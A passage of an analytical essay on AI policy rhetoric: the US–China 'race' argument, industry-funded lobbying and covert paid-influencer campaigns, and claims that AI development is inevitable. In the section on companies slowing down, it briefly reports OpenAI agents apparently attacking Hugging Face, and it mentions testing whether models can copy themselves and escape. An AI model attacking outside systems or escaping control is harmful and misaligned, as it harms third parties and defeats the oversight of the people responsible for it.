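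American companies also spend more on AI. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because large Chinese companies such as Alibaba can pay for research out of their own revenue. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Scott Alexander wrote in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the US had about ten times China's total computing power and that its advantage was growing.

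However, Chinese companies may concentrate on cheap, efficient models because they can't get enough chips, not because they have no interest in AGI. IT Brief UK reports that DeepSeek's chief executive said the problem was never money but bans on advanced chips. A country that holds back for lack of chips could speed up once it had them. A secret programme also wouldn't appear in a five-year plan, just as the original Manhattan Project didn't appear in any public American document. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem, "at any rate in public", to be trying to beat the US to superintelligence, and that neither side shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

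Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a US–China race for global dominance "a fiction" in significant respects, and says the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. On the evidence, this seems too strong for the competition as a whole but about right for a race between governments to AGI. He also fears that telling this story could bring such a race about. After the AI Action Plan opened by declaring that the US was in a race for global dominance, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said it had become very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to make their case.

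### What winning would mean

*The Real Stakes of the AI Race* says of the governments and companies involved, "None of them possess a clear vision of what 'winning' looks like." David Sacks has defined winning as the world running on American technology rather than Chinese. That is a goal about market share, which has no end point, since a company can lose customers one year and win them back the next. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the same White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

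The AI race would have a real finish line only if something like an intelligence explosion happened, with AI systems improving the next generation of AI systems faster and faster. A country that was six months ahead when this began might gain a permanent lead. Rendall and colleagues think such an explosion is possible and see early signs of it in the work that AI already does on AI engineering. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a rival could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other scholars who think espionage would soon wipe out any lead. Mahmood's complaint about distillation supports these doubts, because a lead in models doesn't last long if Chinese developers can copy American models within months.

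Anyone who accepts the intelligence explosion also has to accept much of the case for worrying about AI, and so can't easily dismiss those worries as fantasy while warning that China might win. A system powerful enough to give one country permanent dominance would be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and Rendall and colleagues point out that it might end up dominating both countries. They doubt that the American lead Aschenbrenner argues for would solve the problem. An American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, China might start a war to prevent it, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in using any lead to improve safety.

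### Would a safety rule lose the race?

Whether regulation would let China win depends on the rule. A law that stopped American companies from training new models would erase their lead of six to nine months in that time, if China carried on. Requiring companies to test models before release and report accidents would slow them far less. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, so small companies would be exempt. For the US to lose the race because of a rule like this, paperwork would have to set it back half a year, even though it has several times as much computing power as China.

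The more serious worry is that companies must follow many different state rules at once. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Schruers complains that some states require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they could use to do it. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and mainly measures tax revenue from faster AI adoption, not the US lead over China. Contradictory rules are a good reason to write one national standard, but a poor reason to have none. Schruers himself says that overriding state laws is not a goal in itself.

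The argument also tends to assume that Chinese companies face no rules. David Sacks said that Biden's executive order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But the AI Now Institute notes that Beijing has fined Alibaba and Tencent under antitrust law and passed substantial data-protection laws. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a national standards committee's security requirements, which oblige providers to monitor what users type and to watch for long-term risks. Much of this regulation is censorship, which few Americans would want to copy. Complying with it still takes time and money, and Chinese companies have remained strong competitors while doing so.

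### Other ways to protect a lead

Even if the race is real and the American lead matters, the U.S. government could leave safety rules in place and slow China instead. It began trying to slow China in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the restrictions raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, but that Chinese companies adapted with more efficient models and software.

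*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) describes Trump's announcement on 9 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Two days later he signed the order against state AI laws. Someone who believed that a few months' lead in AI would decide the century would be unlikely to sell the other side the most important input for building it. David Sacks's explanation is that it's better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China into building its own. That makes sense if the contest is for customers, but such a contest gives much weaker grounds for saying that a safety rule could bring disaster.

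The two governments could also agree on limits. Rendall and colleagues want Washington to work on safety with China as well as at home. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* says little of substance came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in autumn 2026, though the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI. Talks may fail, and neither side can easily check what the other is training, but someone deciding whether to support a safety law should know that talks are possible.

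### One threat, opposite policies

Since 2017 people have used the threat from China to ask for very different things.

| Who | What they wanted because of China |
|---|---|
| Altman in 2017, as reported | Billions in government funding for OpenAI |
| Zuckerberg in 2018 | Room to innovate in facial recognition, and no break-up |
| The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
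| Biden's officials and Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell its chips abroad |
| David Sacks | Light regulation, and American technology everywhere |
| The governors' council in 2026 | Safeguards that the public can trust |

Anthropic belongs on the list as much as its critics do. Dario Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, and he wants export controls, which would also hold back some of his company's competitors. Nvidia, which sells the restricted technology, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology.

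In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, accuses Anthropic of "manipulating genuine geopolitical risks" to justify regulations that would cement its dominance. Leamer agrees that there is a race, but he objects that Anthropic defines it as a contest over the most intelligent models, which it happens to be good at. In his view, the real danger is that cheap Chinese models become the world's default. He has a point about the definition. But his main evidence of manipulation is that the policy would suit Anthropic, and diffusion, the policy he prefers, would suit other American companies just as well. His claim that Anthropic wants to restrict open-source AI broadly is his inference from its paper.

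A threat from China can be real even if people use it to argue for opposite policies, just as doctors who agree that a patient has an infection may disagree about the drug. But the threat alone doesn't settle what to do, so a speaker who goes straight from "China is dangerous" to a favourite policy has left out most of the argument. Such arguments can spread without a conspiracy because, as the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, observes, security hawks and large technology companies often both want fewer constraints and faster deployment.

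### Five questions for the SB 1047 slogan

The evidence that a bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI" is weak. Testing would plausibly take some money and time, but nothing known about the two countries' chips or spending suggests that this would put China ahead. California has since passed SB 53, a lighter law on transparency, and in June 2026 David Sacks still estimated the American lead at six to nine months. That is only slight evidence against the claim, because SB 53 is new and requires less than the testing bill.

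Some sources of China messages are more open than others. OpenAI signed its submission, and Babin signed his article. Viewers of the American Edge Project's advertisements could hardly have guessed from its name that Meta was paying, and undisclosed payments to influencers are a worse case of the same problem. Critics of the argument also have backers. Transformer states that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research centres that shaped Biden's approach to China and has close links with Anthropic. Because Transformer disclosed this, readers can take it into account. The article also criticises people whom its funder supported.

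Some fear of China is reasonable, because a government with a long record of surveillance is building a technology with military uses. Fortune (2026) found executives and lawmakers at a Washington conference in March 2026 agreeing that the battle with China is "existential". That description depends on the two weakest claims in the argument, that the race has a finish line and that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. Common Dreams overstates the opposite case when it calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation", and what Biden's officials said in private is evidence against that. But it is right that American politics has a long history of hostility to Chinese people, which can make a message about China feel more convincing than the evidence justifies.

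The slogan's worst fault is that it presents voters with only two outcomes, no bill or Chinese leadership, and leaves out chip controls, a narrower bill and a national standard. Gorin's officials spread alarm about security to get a law passed, whereas here the alarm helps to stop one.

It is harder to judge whether the speakers care about the truth, and they probably differ. A hawk who sincerely thinks the public should fear China more is not a manipulator on Noggle's account, but on Klenk's account it matters why she chose that argument. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A lobbyist who mentions China for that reason chooses the argument because it works, whether or not it gives listeners a reason to agree. The argument doesn't always work, though. The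 Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in autumn 2026, three in four Americans said that AI companies do too little to prevent serious harm.

Conduct over time is a better clue than any single message to whether the argument is manipulative. Since 2018 companies and their allies have used the China argument against limits on facial recognition, antitrust bills, a privacy bill, safety testing and state AI laws. Some of those rules might have helped Chinese companies, and others would have made no difference. But the warning was much the same each time, so the audience couldn't tell from it alone which rules might help Chinese companies.

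## Paid influencers and bought supporter lists

Nathan Leamer's nonprofit, Build American AI, ran advertisements that asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home" by leaving their contact details. The group then boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. "Grassroots" suggests that ordinary people had organised themselves, so the group was partly making a claim about who was behind the message.

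### A dollar a name

Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reports, using data from Google and Meta, that the sign-up advertisements had drawn 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the beginning of March 2026. If nearly all the names on the list came from these advertisements, which seems likely, the group paid a little over a dollar for each name, and about one view in 20 to 24 produced a sign-up.

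The main funder of Transformer also funds AI safety work. Brad Carson, who calls the list "vaporware" in the article, co-leads Public First Action, the main group on the other side. But the spending figures don't depend on anyone's sympathies, because they come from the companies that sold the advertisements.

Build American AI has a reasonable defence. Charities and trade unions also advertise for supporters, and someone who signs up after seeing an advertisement is a real person who may well agree with it. But what the group left out still matters to a member of Congress who wants to know how much voters care. Half a million people who filled in a form once are weaker evidence of that than half a million who went looking for a group to join. The number who later wrote to their representatives would be a better measure.

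Some of them may also have misunderstood what they were joining. One advertisement said "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to "support President Trump's call for a national standard". Either could appeal to someone who wants AI companies to face stricter rules. Apart from the privacy policy, Transformer found only one mention of regulation on the group's website, in a template letter to legislators that read "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". Other advertisements were clearer and opposed "state-by-state AI rules", though the group had never said in detail what a national standard should contain. Representatives of Build American AI did not address Transformer's questions about the campaign.

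The cryptocurrency industry had already used such a list to put pressure on politicians. The exchange Coinbase created Stand With Crypto, which signed up "advocates", graded politicians on their crypto policies and set up local chapters. Transformer judged that few of the advocates became effective organisers, but politicians found it harder to dismiss the industry's demands once they seemed to come from voters. Many people credit that strategy to Chris Lehane, who is now OpenAI's policy chief.

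### Who pays Build American AI?

Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China gain superiority in AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*).

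Unlike a super PAC, Build American AI does not have to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, which is why Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* called it a "dark money" organisation when it launched. The two heads of Leading the Future told Axios they would "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for Bellingcat, puts the total from the same donors at $125 million. The totals differ, but in both accounts a handful of people supplied tens of millions of dollars.

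Much less is publicly known about Build American AI. Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, about what the sign-up advertisements cost. In August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. Koltai found that Leading the Future had paid out only about $52 million by the eve of the November elections, $40 million of it to two other super PACs. On these figures, it can't have given Build American AI more than about $12 million directly. Most of the $50 million must have reached Build American AI some other way, which the group doesn't have to disclose.

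Leading the Future and OpenAI both disputed Leamer's account of his funding. In May 2026 he texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with the heads of Leading the Future. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two heads alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC but had no current role.

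Leamer may have been counting Brockman's personal gift as OpenAI's. That would be an understandable mistake, and it shows why describing a gift from a company's president as made "in a personal capacity" does little to settle for outsiders whether the company was involved. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment on his donations. Brockman later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated news report.

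### How the links gave the influencers away

Build American AI's name also turned up in a more secretive operation. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (16 November 2026), Philip Dowdell concludes that someone had probably been paying more than 80 influencers on X for over a year, through a marketing firm called Urban Legend, to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry.

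Urban Legend's way of paying people left the trail. An influencer would post a shortened link to an article. Anyone who clicked it passed briefly through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, which recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign, before reaching the article. Websites routinely count their own visitors, but here a third party counted the clicks. The firm needed the count because it pays creators for "Conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations, according to terms and conditions that Dowdell found in an archived copy of its web software from December 2023.

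Dowdell had several reasons to think that the tracking address belonged to Urban Legend. In 2022 WIRED identified another domain that the firm used for its campaigns, and links from that domain were already passing through the same tracking address in 2021. Many of the newer links also led to pages whose addresses gave "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor. After Dowdell's organisation contacted the firm with its findings, a new redirect domain appeared, and the next day the influencers' new links ran through it, according to Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China*.

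More than 8,000 posts used the tracking address, most of them about subjects other than AI. Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI among them, each promoting a different web page. The most common messages were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and not loyal enough to the Trump administration, or that the administration was right about chips and China. One article praised the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China as "Trump's latest move to ensure American AI dominance". Others attacked "AI doomers" or argued against regulation. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

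Some of the articles also seem to have been advertisements. Trending Politics, a conservative site, had filed four of its five pieces in these campaigns as sponsored. Upward News, which sells articles as advertising, ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours of publication. A reader could therefore have seen a commentator she trusted recommend what looked like independent journalism, when someone had probably paid for both the recommendation and the article. The sites did not respond to Dowdell, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

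### How much is inference

The evidence is strongest for the links, since anyone can follow one and see where it goes. The evidence that Urban Legend ran the tracking is also strong. Dowdell infers payment for any particular post from the firm's terms, and so writes "likely". The inference is a good one, since one influencer who had shared over a hundred tracked links also posted a referral link to the firm with the words "Wanna be a paid influencer?"

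The evidence is weakest on who paid Urban Legend. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a dark-money group. Several campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser at Innovation Council Action, another dark-money group, which has links to David Sacks. Both groups are therefore plausible clients for some campaigns. TechRadar's *Days after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, journalists unearth covert influence operation* reports that the investigators couldn't establish that either group had financed every campaign, and that they found no conclusive evidence tying Nvidia to the arrangements. Nvidia and the two groups did not respond to requests for comment.

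Cybernews told its readers that "a couple of AI industry dark-money groups paid them all", but the campaigns' contents count against that. Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, received $25 million from OpenAI's president and his wife, so Build American AI would be an odd sponsor for articles attacking OpenAI. Urban Legend has many clients whose aims sometimes conflict, and several of them probably paid for the AI campaigns.

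Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, and Dowdell works there. The Midas Project has more reason to investigate the AI industry than to investigate its critics. Dowdell's method partly makes up for this, because a search for everything that passed through one tracking address would also find campaigns for AI safety. It did find the three cautious articles, but it would miss any safety campaigns that used a different firm.

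Dowdell's tracked links are much better evidence than what Model Republic had ten months earlier, because they are harder to explain innocently. In January 2026 many conservative commentators suddenly turned on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a Republican bill that would have required a review of advanced chip sales to hostile countries. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* argues that they seemed to be working from one script, and raises the possibility that they were paid. But commentators often copy each other without being paid, so similar wording shows coordination at most.

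### Why a hidden sponsor matters

Every sentence in a paid post might be true. The H200 sale might have been a good idea, and some of the influencers probably thought so before anyone offered them money.

Payment matters because the strength of a recommendation as evidence depends on whether the speaker would have said something else if the facts had been different. Suppose a woman has no idea whether the chip sale was wise. She thinks a commentator she follows would praise it eight times in ten if it was wise and twice in ten if it wasn't. When he praises it, she should move from even odds to four to one in favour. If three commentators with equally good and independent judgment all praise it, the odds should rise to 64 to one. But if all three would have posted the same praise for a fee whether or not the sale was wise, she has learned nothing about it from their posts and should still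 be at even odds.

This is why people trust a salesman's praise less than a friend's, if they know who is talking. An influencer's followers tend to treat him as something like a friend, and the client is paying for that trust.

Real cases are less stark, because an influencer may turn down causes he dislikes, so even a paid post is some evidence of his views. An anonymous argument can also be respectable. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist Papers* under the name "Publius", and readers could judge the reasoning without knowing who had written it. Readers can judge the arguments in the articles that the influencers promoted in the same way, but the influencers' endorsements add little except the name attached to them.

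A client could reply that he believes every word of the posts and only wants more people to hear it. On Noggle's account, which clears the sincere optimist, that defends what the posts say about chips, but not the impression that the influencer is volunteering his opinion. The client knows that impression is false and benefits from it, so on that point he is leading the audience astray by his own standards. Influencers who took the money and kept quiet about it are doing the same.

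### The other side's money

Public First Action, which wants stricter AI regulation, is the same legal kind of nonprofit as Build American AI and doesn't have to name its donors either. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| Group | Type | Reported funds | What the public knows about donors |
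|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | $125 million raised | Filings name them |
| Build American AI | Nonprofit | About $50 million in cash, August 2026 | $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025 |
| Public First Action | Nonprofit | $80 million raised | $40 million from Anthropic |

Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action itself, which most donors to such groups don't do, but it was slower to explain what the money was for. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reported the first $20 million in February 2026 as help for candidates, and other news outlets, including Transformer, assumed the same. Anthropic did not say that it had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections until Transformer asked, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither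 Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the reports before then. Transformer thinks the confusion probably helped Public First Action, because politicians thought it was a match for Leading the Future.

The company was clearer in July, when it gave another $20 million. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that the money can't be used to support or oppose any federal, state or local candidate. This restriction limits Anthropic's electoral influence less than it might seem to. Under tax rules, election work can't be the main activity of a nonprofit like Public First Action, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must be less than half of the group's spending. So each dollar of Anthropic's money that the group spends on public education lets it spend nearly a dollar of other donors' money on elections. Koltai found that Public First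 Action had given $24.3 million to three super PACs, and the public can't tell whose money that was.

Dario Amodei openly gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Public First Action has described its work as a fight against "Big Tech", though the only donor it had disclosed at the time was a technology company worth $380 billion.

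Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 midterm elections, and found that both networks often ran advertisements that didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that told Democrats in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action funds one super PAC that advertised for a Republican in Texas and another that advertised for a Democrat there. Their advertisements also seemed to support or criticise Trump depending on the voters they targeted.

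These advertisements disclosed their immediate sponsors by naming the super PACs that paid for them, such as American Mission or Jobs and Democracy. A determined viewer could trace the money one step further in official filings. But viewers could not tell from the names or the advertisements that the sponsors cared about AI. The sponsors resemble Gorin's candidate who argues for whatever the polls favour. Voters may have had good reasons to prefer McAdams or Gober, but the sponsors had different reasons.

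Campaign strategists would say they talk about what voters care about, as lobbies for other causes do. This is true of American elections, and neither network invented the practice, but it is a weaker excuse for groups whose stated purpose is to win a public argument about AI. Public First Action did run some campaigns about AI. Birnbaum describes its plans to promote Republican senator Pete Ricketts for supporting controls on chip exports.

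By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many were in safe seats. After the vote, McAdams called for "federal guardrails" on AI. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

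## The claim that AI cannot be stopped

Most of the messages discussed so far try to persuade people that restraining AI would be a mistake. An inevitability claim holds that AI development will happen whatever anyone decides. This makes such persuasion unnecessary, because if nothing can stop AI, there is no point in asking whether anyone should.

### What the Senate heard

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, which included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She used thematic analysis, sorting passages of the testimony by recurring ideas, to identify shared understandings of AI. Three kept coming up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies build it in line with American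 values.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, made the plainest claim that AI is inevitable. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he said, because the algorithms are public and software can go anywhere at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker also said there was no way to put the genie back. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of experts' calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules. Leach concludes that this thinking led senators to treat slowing AI as unworkable, even though Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

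Leach's evidence shows that witnesses and senators used similar language, but it doesn't show that the senators got the idea from the industry. Booker mentioned the genie in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Leach also writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but on her list only eight of the 21 witnesses were executives speaking for technology companies. The others included professors, media executives, a state official and former insiders, and several wanted strict rules.

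The senators were also more willing to limit AI than Leach suggests. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the first hearing, Blumenthal opened by saying that some uses of AI were so risky that Congress should restrict or even ban them. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said that "the answer has not yet been written". That September the two senators introduced their own framework for risk-based rules at a hearing, as *Building A.I. Regulatory Frameworks* describes. Blumenthal thought a pause was hopeless, but his gold rush comparison supports regulation, since he was complaining that there were too few law enforcers.

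Sam Altman of OpenAI didn't tell the senators that AI was unstoppable either. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He asked for a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to take a licence away. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and wanted independent auditors to check the results. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency, but she said that AI systems were "within our control today".

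Altman took it for granted that someone would build powerful AI. When Senator Chris Coons asked how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release, Altman defended releasing systems step by step so that people had time to get used to them. He contrasted this with building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once". Leach calls this a false choice because it leaves out building more slowly or not at all. She has a point, but Coons had asked about release, and the agency Altman wanted could have refused to license a system. Two years later, Altman was asking Congress for regulation that would not slow his company down.

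### Four claims in one word

People who call AI inevitable may mean any of four things.

1. Someone will build it.
2. No one can slow it.
3. You must adapt.
4. You may not object.

Speakers often give evidence that someone will build superintelligence and then talk as if they had also shown that no one can influence who builds it or when. But a government may be certain that a new strain of flu will reach the country and still save many lives by delaying it until a vaccine is ready. In the same way, even if someone is bound to build superintelligence, it could matter a great deal who does it and whether it takes three years or thirty.

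"You must adapt" is often good advice for one person but poor advice for a legislature. An illustrator can't stop companies from selling image generators, so she may do well to learn to use one, but a legislature can decide what companies may sell. In *The sound of inevitability*, Renner points out that such talk replaces the question of whether people want a certain future with the question of how they will adapt to it. One of his examples is former IBM head Ginni Rometty's remark that AI will not replace humans, but people who use it will replace people who don't. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether companies should replace people.

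Once people accept that they must adapt, objecting can look foolish. Michael Rothschild, who argued that capitalism was inevitable, said that being for or against a natural phenomenon was "a waste of time and mental energy". Leach quotes him and retells a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner. University of California researchers developed a tomato-harvesting machine that suited large farms, and an estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared. An organisation representing farm workers sued, arguing that the university had spent public money on something that benefited a few private interests. Many people saw the critics as enemies of technology or progress, but calling the machine progress did not answer the workers' complaint about who had paid for it and who had gained from it.

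In *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024) examined more than 1,200 company statements, scholarly articles, policy papers and other items. They describe a common version of the claim, which is that if we don't build AI, an enemy country will. This turns a prediction into a reason to hurry, as the China argument does. Their short conference paper gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how common this version is.

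### Why slowing AI might be impossible

There are good reasons to think that someone will build far more powerful AI and that no one can do much to slow it. Many companies in several countries are trying, so if one drops out, its customers, staff and investors can go to the others. Researchers publish much of what they learn, and some companies let anyone download their full models, which can't be recalled afterwards. Better chips and algorithms also keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability, so a rule that has to cover only a few giant companies today might later have to cover hundreds of small ones.

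Treaties may not help much. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Inspectors can recognise a missile silo, but they cannot easily tell from outside a data centre whether it is training a new model or running an old one. At the first hearing, Durbin worried that an American agency would have no power over AI from abroad.

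Governments have restrained other technologies, but mostly ones that were easier to give up. Lasers designed to blind soldiers, which an international agreement banned in 1995, offered little profit. The gases that damaged the ozone layer were profitable, but manufacturers could switch to substitutes. AI could be profitable in nearly every industry, and it has no substitute.

### Technologies that people did restrain

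Dally's genie image fits algorithms that are already public but fits future systems poorly, because training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. Very few companies can supply them, and Dally's is the main one. Altman made much the same point at the first hearing. He mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and said the US could set international standards through the chip supply chain and its power over the companies. He thought this sounded impractical but was "actually workable".

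In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Treaties, inspections and pressure from allies helped limit their spread, as did the difficulty of getting enriched uranium and plutonium, which play a role similar to that of advanced chips in AI.

Biologists have restrained themselves with less help from governments. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year, and then the work resumed. Self-restraint worked much less well in 2018, when He Jiankui announced in China that he had helped to create gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison. His case shows that someone may break almost any rule, but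 no industry producing gene-edited babies has followed.

A technology that looks unstoppable sometimes stalls without anyone restraining it. The AI Now Institute recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly because it feared Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed even by its own standards.

In 2026 AI companies slowed some of their own work. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and it later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model after internal safety tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several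 weeks that summer.

The heads of both companies then argued for restraint. In September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that development needed to be paced and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

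These pauses lasted only weeks, the companies were reacting to problems with their own systems, and competitors kept working. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and Donald Trump said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". So someone may still build superintelligence eventually. But it is hard to maintain that no one can slow AI when two of the leading developers did slow down.

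### How the claim can make itself true

A forecast about what people will do can change what they do. The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using the example of a sound bank that collapses because a false rumour leads its depositors to withdraw their money.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose ten developers are building powerful systems. All of them would like to slow down together, but each will slow down only if it expects at least six of the other nine to do the same. At first, each expects seven others to slow down, so all ten do. Each then finds that nine others slowed down, more than it expected.

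Now suppose that before they decide, a famous executive announces that no one will slow down, and all ten believe him. Each now expects no other company to slow down, so none does. The executive seems to have been right, but the developers have the same goals and technology as before. His announcement changed only what they expect of each other.

He doesn't have to convince all of them. The table shows what happens if he convinces only some and the rest can see how many have given up on slowing.

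| Developers he convinces | Developers still willing to slow | Willing others each of these can count on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | All ten slow |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | Seven slow |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | None slows |
| 10 | 0 | – | None slows |

If he convinces three, the other seven can each count on six others, which is just enough. If he convinces a fourth, the remaining six can each count on only five, so they give up too. An announcement in the other direction could be just as powerful, so a company has good reason to make its promises in public.

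The example depends on developers who would slow down if enough others did. The executive's announcement would change nothing if every developer would race whatever the others did, in which case he would be right, or if every developer would slow down alone. Nobody knows how many real developers are in each group, though Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's suggests that at least some companies pay attention to what the others do. If AI development does race ahead, that won't prove it was inevitable, because the people who said it was may have helped cause it.

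Governments can also make the claim come true. The AI Now Institute says that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". But it also says that the Biden and Trump administrations both used investment and executive power to push American companies ahead. Bareis and Katzenbach, cited in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), found that policy documents from China, the US, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. They argue that this becomes self-reinforcing, because governments that have invested in AI need a return.

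### Coming to like what seems certain

Inevitability claims might also change what people want. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party shortly before the 2000 US presidential election. They gave groups different information about how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win, then asked how desirable each result would be. Democrats and Republicans found a candidate's victory more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if they opposed him, but people with no party did not.

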